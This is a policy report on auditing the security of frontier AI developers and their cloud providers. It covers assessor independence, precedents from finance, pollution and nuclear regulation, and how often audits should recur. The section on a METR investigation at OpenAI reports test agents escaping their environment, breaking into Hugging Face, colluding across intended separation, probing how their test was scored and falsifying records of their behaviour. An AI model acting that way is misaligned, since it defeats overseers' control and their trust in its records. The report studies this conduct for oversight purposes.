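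Guo and Tomlinson also argue that the usual audit, a snapshot on one date, suits AI data centres poorly because models and data change constantly. They call for automatic records of each access, which operators would have to build in from the start. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, had called for NIST to lead work on a dedicated standard. The 2026 draft is a foundation for one, but assessors cannot yet certify anyone against it.

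### Would "critical infrastructure" status help?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns each a federal agency to coordinate its protection. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth. ARI would include the whole AI sector, from chip factories to the companies that train models.

Lee writes that a 2024 presidential memorandum already designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure, while the American Security Project complains that they lack a designation. The disagreement is mostly about whether data centres have their own sector. The American Security Project accepts that AI data centres fall under several existing sectors, but objects that different agencies therefore supervise them under different rules.

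ARI applies four tests for a new sector from CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The sector should be coherent, disrupting it should cause severe damage, existing rules should leave a gap, and coordination should help to fill that gap. AI arguably passes the second and third tests, but coherence is harder to show. Space systems were denied their own sector in 2024 partly because officials thought they were already part of many others, and one could say the same of AI. ARI replies that regulators had authority over the main functions of space systems, whereas nobody has comparable authority over AI, and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no close parallel elsewhere.

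Even if ARI is right, designation would not amount to an audit. It would give the industry a lead agency, channels for sharing warnings and, under both proposals, duties to report incidents. These would be useful, especially since the American Security Project says operators rarely report physical intrusions. For auditors seeking access, however, designation matters less than the task force that ARI separately asks Congress to have CISA create, which would audit AI data centres' physical, cyber and personnel security. ARI also asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines.

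### How finance supervises its cloud companies

European financial regulators do more than read certificates. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology suppliers and, for important services, to secure contractual rights of access, inspection and audit. It also lets regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

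One of the authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, then make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, it can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. These fines don't apply to weak security itself. The strongest threat is that national regulators can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using the supplier.

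Britain has a separate regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury names the companies, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise the services that matter to financial stability. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not named any. Once named, a company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption and rehearse its response to incidents with a sample of its customers. Neither regime relieves banks of their own duties.

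Shared tests may be the most useful idea for AI. DORA requires selected financial firms to let skilled attackers test their live systems, normally at least every three years. If testing a cloud company for one bank could endanger its other customers, the company can hire an outside tester for a pooled test covering several banks. AI developers could similarly place dummy weights on rented machines, have testers try to reach them from a neighbouring account, and share the result with every developer on the same system. Each developer would still have to test its own accounts and keys.

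The financial rules would need a different emphasis for AI compute, however. Financial regulators worried above all that one cloud failure could stop many banks at once. A cloud company can't hide an outage from its customers for long, but the theft of model weights may not interrupt service at all. A supervisor for AI compute would therefore have to spend less time on recovery plans and more on administrators' access, firmware and outgoing data.

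### One audit per provider, per developer or per site

If five developers each rent from the same four cloud companies, and each company uses ten sites for the work, auditing each company once for all its customers takes four audits. Having each developer's auditor examine each company takes twenty, and auditing every site once takes forty.

If five AI developers rent from the same cloud provider, a single shared audit can be more thorough than five separate ones, as well as less expensive. The hypervisor, administrative tools and firmware update process are likely to be much the same across the provider's sites, so one expert team with several months will probably understand them better than five teams with a few weeks each. Fewer outsiders will also see other customers' secrets. But if that team misses a fault, all five developers are exposed, and each may have stopped looking for faults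 because the provider had a certificate. The team also can't see how each developer has configured its own part of the system, which is where Capital One made the mistake that led to its 2019 breach.

Auditing a provider separately through each developer is the best way to find gaps between companies, because each audit follows the weights from the developer's storage to every machine it rents. The developer has a strong interest in the findings, and a second auditor may notice what the first missed. But the provider has to answer the same questions for each developer and has good reason to limit what each auditor sees. A small developer might pay for an audit and get little more than the standard report.

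Site audits are useful for checking what differs between sites, such as guards, cabling, contractors and whether staff prop doors open. They are a poor way to examine what all the sites share. Checking the same firmware at every site, for example, is mostly wasted effort unless the aim is to find sites that missed an update.

Combining the three approaches makes more sense than using any one alone, though the balance between them changes in harder cases. An assessor would audit each provider once for everything its customers share. The developer's auditor would cover keys, configuration and the list of who is responsible for each control, and would have the right to re-examine anything in the provider's report that looks doubtful. Site visits would focus on places that hold top-tier weights, plus a random sample of the rest.

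When a provider's data centre is abroad, a foreign partner may own the building and hire the guards, and it may not follow the provider's own procedures, even if those are excellent. Local law may also restrict inspectors or force staff to admit the police. Under DORA, EU overseers can inspect a supplier's premises outside the bloc only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. A visit is therefore essential before any model weights arrive, and a developer should keep the weights elsewhere if the host country won't allow one.

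An audit could not prevent some dangers, such as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes American-linked sites abroad. An auditor could at least check which model weights such a site holds and whether staff could make them unreadable in an emergency. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* sets out a project to assess the wider risks of building abroad, which developers have a reason to do because capacity at home is limited.

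A developer that owns its data centre, as Google does when it trains models on its own chips in its own buildings, avoids many of the security gaps that arise between companies. But it also has no outside customer who might demand proof that the site is secure. A scheme that audits only companies selling cloud services could miss a private training site, so there is good reason to define the scheme's scope by what happens in the building. The developer's audit should cover the whole site, and outside suppliers of hardware and firmware still need checking.

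**A provider that also trains rival models.** Anthropic rents computing from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. If Anthropic's auditor examined Google's administrative systems, the auditor might learn about Gemini. Google's staff may be able to infer from power use and bookings when Anthropic is training something large, even if they never access the weights. A single assessor working for all customers is better here because neither rival has to open its systems to the other. The assessor should try to reach a customer's machines and usage records from an ordinary account on the provider's model-building team, and should report the result to the customer without letting the provider edit it.

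## Who should do the audit and what makes an assessor independent

An assessor of Google's cloud would have to be acceptable to both Anthropic and Google, and the report would be of little use to the public unless outsiders believed it too. All of them would ask whether the assessor was independent, but independence can mean several things. For example, a non-profit that refuses a company's money may still need its permission to enter the building, while a government inspector who doesn't need permission may hope to work for the company in a year.

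### Six parts of independence

A company that says only ten people can read its model weights would not want an audit report to show that fourteen people and three automated programs can. Whether readers learn this depends partly on how independent the assessor is, and outsiders can check most of that from contracts and accounts.

| Question | What the company could do | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
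| Who appoints the assessor? | Pick one with a lenient reputation | The selection record, including rejected candidates |
| Who pays? | Hint that next year's contract is still open | The contract, and the client's share of the assessor's income |
| Who can dismiss the assessor? | End the work when the count looks bad | The termination clause |
| Who sets the scope? | Leave out the research cluster | The first and last drafts of the scope |
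| Does the assessor also sell advice or repairs? | Offer a bigger consulting contract | A list of all business between the two |
| Does the assessor need goodwill for future access? | Fail to invite it back | Any legal or long-term right of access |

The scope of an audit deserves particular suspicion because a company can use it to mislead without asking anyone to lie. For example, a company might claim that ten people can access its model weights when fourteen can. If the audit covers only the production servers, and the other four people work on the research cluster, an honest auditor will confirm the company's figure.

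An auditor that sells other services to the company it audits can be biased towards finding too many faults or too few. A firm that also repairs security faults gains from finding many, and after the repairs it would be judging its own work. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies whose books they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors.

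An assessor's dependence on a company's goodwill is harder to police, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to hire the assessor again without cancelling anything or giving a reason.

### Auditors whom the polluter paid

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors write comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit regular reports from an outside auditor, whom the plants used to choose and pay. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

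Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers sent their own teams to plants in both groups to measure the true emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people can't fully explain the difference. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

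The lesson about payment applies well to AI, because frontier developers choose most of their assessors, as Gujarat's factories did. A common fund would also cost little compared with one training run. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so five developers would together need to contribute at least $5 million a year.

Re-checking works less well for security audits than for pollution audits. A second team could re-test a fifth of RAND's 262 SL3 controls, about 52, in roughly two working weeks at five a day. But the results would be harder to interpret than a repeat measurement of a chimney's emissions, which an engineer can expect to be similar the next morning. Two competent testers may disagree about how easily an insider could get round a control, so a disagreement would not show that either had been dishonest.

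Random assignment is the part of the Gujarat trial that would transfer least well to AI audits. If only four firms can audit a training cluster and two of them already sell services to the developer, the random choice is between just two firms. The trial also changed appointment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell from it which change had the most effect. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, whereas no American regulator has comparable power over the security of a frontier developer.

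### Approved scanners that missed faults

Paying auditors from a common fund does not keep them from missing security problems. Many online shops that take card payments must pass regular security scans by a company from an approved list. A council founded by the major card brands keeps the list, and each shop chooses and pays its own scanning company.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop with 35 vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off, then had six scanning services examine it. None fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and the researchers found that services issued certificates despite major vulnerabilities. They then ran their own simple scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

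The study did not vary who paid, so it can't show that the scanners were lenient to please their customers. Cheap automated scans may just miss a lot. An expert team that spends months at a frontier developer provides a very different service, and the 86% figure doesn't measure how often such a team would fail.

The researchers' method is more useful for AI than their failure rate. A body that licensed auditors could build a small cluster, plant thirty faults in it, including an undeclared copy of some dummy weights, and count how many each applicant found. The card council already tests scanning companies before it approves them, so an AI licensing body should also repeat the test after licensing, without telling the auditor which job is the test.

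### Four possible assessors

Government inspectors, licensed private firms, an industry body and an invited non-profit have different weaknesses. The ratings below are rough judgements because none of the four has yet audited a frontier developer's security at scale.

| Assessor | Independence | Skill | Security clearance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Need no fee or invitation, but face political pressure | Would have to hire from the companies they inspect | Easiest to arrange | Small, and dependent on budgets |
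| Licensed private firms | The company usually appoints and pays | Strong in ordinary security, with less experience of AI clusters | Common at defence contractors, rare elsewhere | Can probably grow fastest |
| Industry body | Answers to the companies it inspects | Can borrow working engineers | Varies by member | Limited by what members lend |
| Invited non-profit | Can refuse payment but needs the invitation | Strong on model behaviour, less proven on networks and buildings | Uncommon | Very small |

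One argument for government inspectors is that there are few companies to audit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's proposed federal framework, under which large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Khan points out that programmes such as FedRAMP use private assessors because officials could not handle the volume themselves. That reason is weak when there are roughly five frontier developers. Officials might also start sooner, because a private profession would first have to be created and certified. They would avoid the conflict of interest of being paid by the company they audit, and would work close to classified information that only the government holds.

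But five audits a year would be too few for security, because the compute providers also have to be audited. Adding four large cloud companies would bring the number to nine, not counting visits to individual sites. If each audit took eight people six months, the agency would need 36 assessors, which is still a small office. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, though CAISI would have many other duties.

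Finding the 36 people would be harder. Khan notes that few people outside the developers have the necessary expertise, that faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with industry, and that a revolving door is almost unavoidable. The advantage in clearances is also smaller than it looks, because there are not yet usable channels for passing classified material to CAISI's evaluators. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable if the volume of work grew.

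Officials are not independent of everyone either. They answer to politicians, and a government may buy the models it inspects and want its own companies to beat foreign ones. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies to their own devices. Such a president could decline to instruct an inspectorate to use its powers, even if it had all the legal powers it needed.

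Brundage and colleagues prefer a field of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do all the auditing themselves. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the answer. Their argument is still a good one, because private firms can pay market salaries and work in several countries. Clients can also leave an incompetent firm for another, while a country with a single government inspectorate has no alternative. But private firms need the changes to appointment and payment that Gujarat tested. Without them, they would start with the same incentives as auditors under the old system.

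Nuclear power offers a respectable example of auditing by an industry body, although such a body seems the least independent choice. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams include engineers from other operators' plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that the institute raised standards because an accident at one plant would hurt the whole industry, and because a government regulator backed it. AI companies share some of that fear, but they compete with one another, whereas the utilities of the time mostly served separate territories. OpenAI would not willingly show its training cluster to engineers on loan from Google. An AI industry body would therefore need its own permanent staff, and would lose the main advantage of borrowing engineers from its members.

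A public body could appoint auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, as the Gujarat fund did, while private firms did most of the inspecting. Officials with security clearances would matter most at SL4 and SL5, where an assessor without access to intelligence may not know which attacks to test for. They would add less at SL3, since RAND's experts largely agreed about what criminals can do.

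### Six days at OpenAI

In practice, frontier developers have invited non-profits to do the assessment, and the limits of this arrangement showed in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike was already advising OpenAI on what the models had done inside the affected networks.

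The next day, according to MeriTalk, a coalition led by the heads of ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the Trump administration to investigate with independent auditors and judge whether existing safeguards had been adequate. METR's investigation, by contrast, was voluntary and went ahead on terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what they could see:

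- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged;
- about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning;
- nine OpenAI researchers, whom they questioned in some depth.

The assessors could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. The assessors also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

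METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their behaviour. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications, and METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

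The investigators had good evidence that they were seeing nearly everything relevant to these questions. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. They said the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in it. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main channel. A security auditor could use the same kind of sampling to test a company's list of systems that hold weights.

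Time was a much worse problem. Many of the records were millions of tokens long. A two-million-token record is about 1.5 million words, which takes about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, so they could have read one such record and part of another. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. An assessor could instead run part of the analysis on a model from one of the client's competitors, but the client would then have to let its logs leave the company.

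The engagement has a mixed record on the six parts of independence. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the planned repairs and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. A security auditor would have begun with those subjects. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the terms, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without the text disclosing it.

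METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Even if those conclusions are sound, METR might have written something different if it had held a legal right to return. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how training had produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

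### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for this, which is that outsiders who see only the finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development or judge the procedures around the model. Apollo is an evaluator and gains work if companies agree, but the Hugging Face breach supports its argument because the behaviour involved arose well before any public release.

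Accenture, whose evaluators Anthropic pays for, shows how a well-qualified assessor can fall short on independence. The two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the people who run the joint business have a reason to keep Anthropic happy, and readers can't tell whether those people ever speak to the evaluators.

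Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement with METR on 15 October. Under its criteria, evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object to a redaction in public.

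METR's position has improved quickly. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). But Anthropic gives most other evaluators less access. Those at the lowest of its three levels, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and still need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choices but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR's main assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. It studies the inner workings of models mainly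 to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a term that would cause trouble in a security audit. Suppose an engineer mentions a spare copy of the weights that the team keeps for debugging. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the auditor couldn't find the copy, the auditor could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes, but interviews are often the only way to learn what people do when nobody is checking.

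Staff also have to feel safe talking to the assessor. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whoever is right, an assessor would need a written promise that employees may answer its questions without punishment.

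Six people is also a small team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected comments from security firms. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrote that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the volume of internal documents would absorb most of their time. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell and Strand are judging it by different standards. A team of six is large enough to investigate a few well-chosen questions about model behaviour, but not to also inspect 262 security controls, the lab's compute providers and the documents.

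The published briefs for embedded evaluators mostly concern how models behave and whether the company would notice a problem. None centres on whether a thief could copy the weights. But the evaluators have worked out some practical arrangements that a security auditor will need, such as offices, accounts and rules for disputed redactions. Their teams would need network and data-centre specialists before they could do the rest of a security audit.

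### The assessor as a target

An auditor of five developers may hold descriptions of weaknesses at all five, and is likely to have a smaller security budget than any of them.

METR has already attracted attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the spring. In March, a researcher put an application online with a fault that silently disabled its login check. An intruder stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and because a developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit. METR could accept credits with a limit and still follow its policy of refusing payment, and it has since added spending alerts where possible.

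In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems in a sustained campaign. During the same period, METR had accidentally opened a route to unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some material from private models by mistake. An outside researcher reported the fault. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes they obtained no sensitive data in either incident. METR had sorted its information into four classes and held a SOC 2 Type I report, but neither prevented a sensitive file from ending up in the wrong class.

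METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and paid for more staged attacks. A security auditor would need to go further, because a list of a client's unfixed vulnerabilities is more useful to an attacker than most test results. Government inspectors would face the same danger on a larger scale. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

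For consistency, an assessor's files would have to meet the same security level as the assets they describe. For an SL3 client, the assessor's office would need 262 controls, which a small non-profit could hardly afford. The affordable alternative is to leave all notes on the client's premises, but the client could then alter them.

An auditor can detect changes to a company's files between visits by keeping cryptographic hashes of them instead of copies. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A thief who stole the hashes could learn practically nothing from them about the company's defences. On the next visit, the auditor would recalculate the hashes and ask first about any file that was missing or whose hash no longer matched.

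## How often an audit should be repeated

An auditor who returns after a year and recalculates the hashes will find that many no longer match, even at an honest company, because engineers add servers, copy files and change permissions every week. The audit report describes the company's security at the time of the visit, but customers and governments may rely on it for years.

### Why a result goes out of date

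Suppose an auditor confirms in January that ten people can copy a model's weights. By June, two of them have left the company, but one of those two still has a working account. A new data centre holds a second copy, and its technicians were not on the January list.

An audit result can also lose value when the company's security controls stay the same. If attackers discover a flaw in software that the company has used for years, its defences are immediately weaker. Controls that were good enough for last year's model may also be too weak for a new one that can help design a pathogen, even if they still pass the same tests.

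Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and how the company deploys it, and to lapse or drop to a lower rating when a condition no longer holds. A security audit's conclusion, for example, might hold only for two named storage systems, and only while the same three administrators can grant access. Deciding which changes require a new assessment is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on any.

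### An illustration in numbers

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and audits take place every T years. The chance that nothing has changed by time t after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time in which the state that the auditor assessed still holds:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

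The table assumes four material changes a year, and its last column also assumes that only one change in ten seriously harms security. Both figures are invented.

| Time between audits | Share of time with no material change | Share of time with no harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 58% |
| 1 year | 25% | 82% |
| 3 months | 63% | 95% |
| 1 month | 85% | 98% |

If there are four changes a year, the first comes an average of three months after an audit. A yearly audit is therefore current for about three months out of twelve, and an audit done every three years is current for about three months out of thirty-six.

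The model assumes that changes are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that a single change puts the whole result out of date. Real changes tend to cluster around a release or a move to a new site, which leaves longer quiet periods and makes the true shares somewhat higher. The model also assumes that an audit takes no time. If the report appears three months after the inspection, it has only a 37% chance of still being current that day.

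A change does not always make a system less secure, since a new server may be better protected than the old one. The middle column measures how long the auditor's description stays true, while the last column is closer to what a worried customer wants to know. The last column is calculated as if nobody notices a harmful change before the next audit. On these figures, moving from yearly to quarterly audits raises the share from 82% to 95% but requires four times as many audits. Whether that is worth paying for depends mostly on the proportion of changes that do harm, and there are no public figures on this for any frontier developer.

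### Calendar, triggers and monitoring

A fixed calendar is the easiest schedule to write into a law or contract, and a company can't avoid an audit by arguing that nothing important has happened. But the audit dates don't adjust when the risk changes. A developer audited every March may open a new data centre in April, and auditors wouldn't examine it for another eleven months.

With triggers, an assessor returns after an event such as a new model, a new site, a breach or a test result showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This focuses the auditing effort on what has changed. But someone has to notice the event and report it, and the company usually knows about it first.

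Continuous monitoring uses software to check certain facts all the time and raise an alert when one changes. It is the only practical way to keep up with access lists and storage settings, though it misses the same things as any automated scan.

Brundage and colleagues would combine deep reviews every year or half-year for slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews triggered by training runs, releases and incidents, and automated checks for settings that change daily. They count a company's general security posture among the slow-moving matters, which seems right for buildings and vetting rules but not for the list of people who can access the model weights. Mitch and colleagues add quarterly risk reports in the strictest of their proposed schemes, which would give an auditor a regular occasion to ask questions between visits.

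### Mock attacks and reported events at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have long used all three methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating plants and sends specialists on a fixed schedule. Plants also report the availability of their intrusion detection systems every quarter.

The NRC's most demanding scheduled inspection is the "force-on-force" inspection, a mock commando attack. The NRC ran these about once every eight years before the attacks of September 2001, and Congress later required them at least once every three years. Inspectors spend a week touring the plant and developing scenarios. About two weeks later, a mock adversary force with laser equipment tries to reach and "destroy" enough machinery to damage the reactor.

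The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 such exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. The defenders succeeded in 30, failed in two and had a marginal result in one. The NRC says that even after two decades, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. This is a reason to repeat staged attacks at an AI company, as well as document reviews.

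Plants must also report certain events quickly. TRTR's *New Physical Security Event Notification and Suspicious Activity Reporting Rule* (2023), a set of training slides, gives a reporting deadline of one hour for an attempted theft of sensitive nuclear material and four hours for contraband brought into a protected area. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) then lists the response officials should consider. The AI equivalents in the last column are only suggestions.

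| Event at a plant | Response to consider | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder inside the protected area | Incident investigation team, the highest level | Intruder in the system that stores the weights |
| Confirmed tampering with important security equipment | Augmented inspection team | Someone has altered the access logs |
| Lost or stolen weapon | Special inspection | Lost administrator key |

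Even when an event meets a criterion, officials judge how serious it was before deciding whether to send a team. The NRC's inspector general recommended a better-defined screening process, with examples for both safety and security events. If a regulator with decades of experience needed that advice, an AI scheme should not rely on an undefined phrase such as "significant incident".

Nuclear inspections can also be further apart than their schedule suggests. Under the NRC's *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026), an inspection due "every three years" must happen once in each fixed three-year period, not within three years of the last one. A plant inspected in the first month of one period and the last month of the next could go almost six years between inspections. A lapse in government funding also paused routine inspections for six weeks in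 late 2025 and helped delay one plant's mock attack until the following year.

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a lighter programme. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps one NRC-run exercise per inspection until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, plants will run their own exercises and the NRC will only observe. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom said that plant operators "know their facilities better than we do" and would make the scenarios more realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the country was giving up an independent test. Both points can be right, but a test gives outsiders weaker evidence when the people being tested design it, even if they repeat it often.

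The commissioners also lengthened the interval between cybersecurity inspections from two years to three, although these inspections had produced 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff argued that a fairly new requirement naturally produces many findings at first and that compliance had improved. They conceded that the longer interval could delay the discovery of faults that plants miss.

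The drop in findings is weak support for inspecting less. Total security findings fell by 48% between 2024 and 2025, but the NRC also completed 10% fewer inspections and in June 2025 told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples. The NRC attributes part of the drop to its own change of approach. Anyone who lengthened the interval between AI audits because auditors were finding less would need to show that the auditors were still checking as thoroughly as before.

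### The defence contractors' three-year certificate

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in response to the basic faults its inspector general found in 2019. For many contracts involving sensitive information, an accredited outside assessor checks the contractor against the 110 requirements, and the certificate lasts three years. Each year in between, a senior company official must affirm that the company still complies.

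The rules also require a contractor to get a new assessment after a significant change to its network's architecture or boundary, such as a merger. Routine changes within the assessed boundary need only the yearly affirmation. This trigger would not suit AI, because putting a more capable model on the same servers doesn't change the boundary and so wouldn't prompt a new assessment.

A three-year interval may be reasonable for a company that changes slowly. For a parts supplier that makes one material change every two years, the formula gives 52%, compared with 8% for a developer that makes four a year. The yearly affirmation gives an executive a reason to ask whether anything has changed, but it is self-attestation, so it doesn't raise either figure. The military's intervals of three to seven years for its critical assets are also less suitable for AI companies that change quickly.

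### What frequent audits cost

Four AAL-2 audits a year would cost a leading developer at least $4 million, but the fee matters less than the shortage of assessors. By the earlier estimate, yearly audits would need 36 people, so quarterly audits would need 144, and each extra person adds to the risk of leaks.

Engineers also spend time preparing for an audit by collecting records, booking meetings and fixing obvious faults. Only part of this work improves security, and the rest just improves the paperwork. Nuclear operators told the NRC that a more flexible inspection programme would be harder to prepare for. That is a fair concern about staffing, but inspectors also learn more about how a plant normally runs when it can't fully prepare for them.

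Auditors can save much of this time by repeating only the tests of parts that change quickly and leaving the rest, such as walls and shielding, for a yearly full audit. Suppose 40 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls concern accounts, permissions and storage settings. At the earlier pace of five controls a day, testing those 40 takes eight working days, compared with about 52 for the whole set. One full audit and three short ones would take about 76 days a year, compared with about 210 for four full audits.

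### A developer with a new model every two months

Yearly audits plus triggers can become impractical when a developer releases models often. If a developer released six models a year and each release triggered a full audit by eight people for six months, three teams, or 24 assessors, would be on the premises at any time. Each team would report on a model that the developer had already replaced twice.

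The trigger therefore has to start a review whose size matches the change. Suppose four of the six models use the same storage systems, sites and access rules as their predecessors, one needs a new data centre, and one crosses a capability threshold. Two assessors could spend a week on each of the four routine releases, checking that those arrangements have not changed. Four assessors could spend a month on each of the other two. These reviews and the yearly audit would together take 58 person-months, about a fifth more than the yearly audit alone.

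If the developer makes ten material changes a year and these reviews promptly deal with eight, the state that the auditors assessed will be current 43% of the time, compared with 10% under the yearly audit alone. The two missed changes are likely to be ones that nobody thought to list, such as a manager giving a whole department access for one urgent project. Automated monitoring of permissions could catch that kind of change, and the yearly audit would have to look for the rest.

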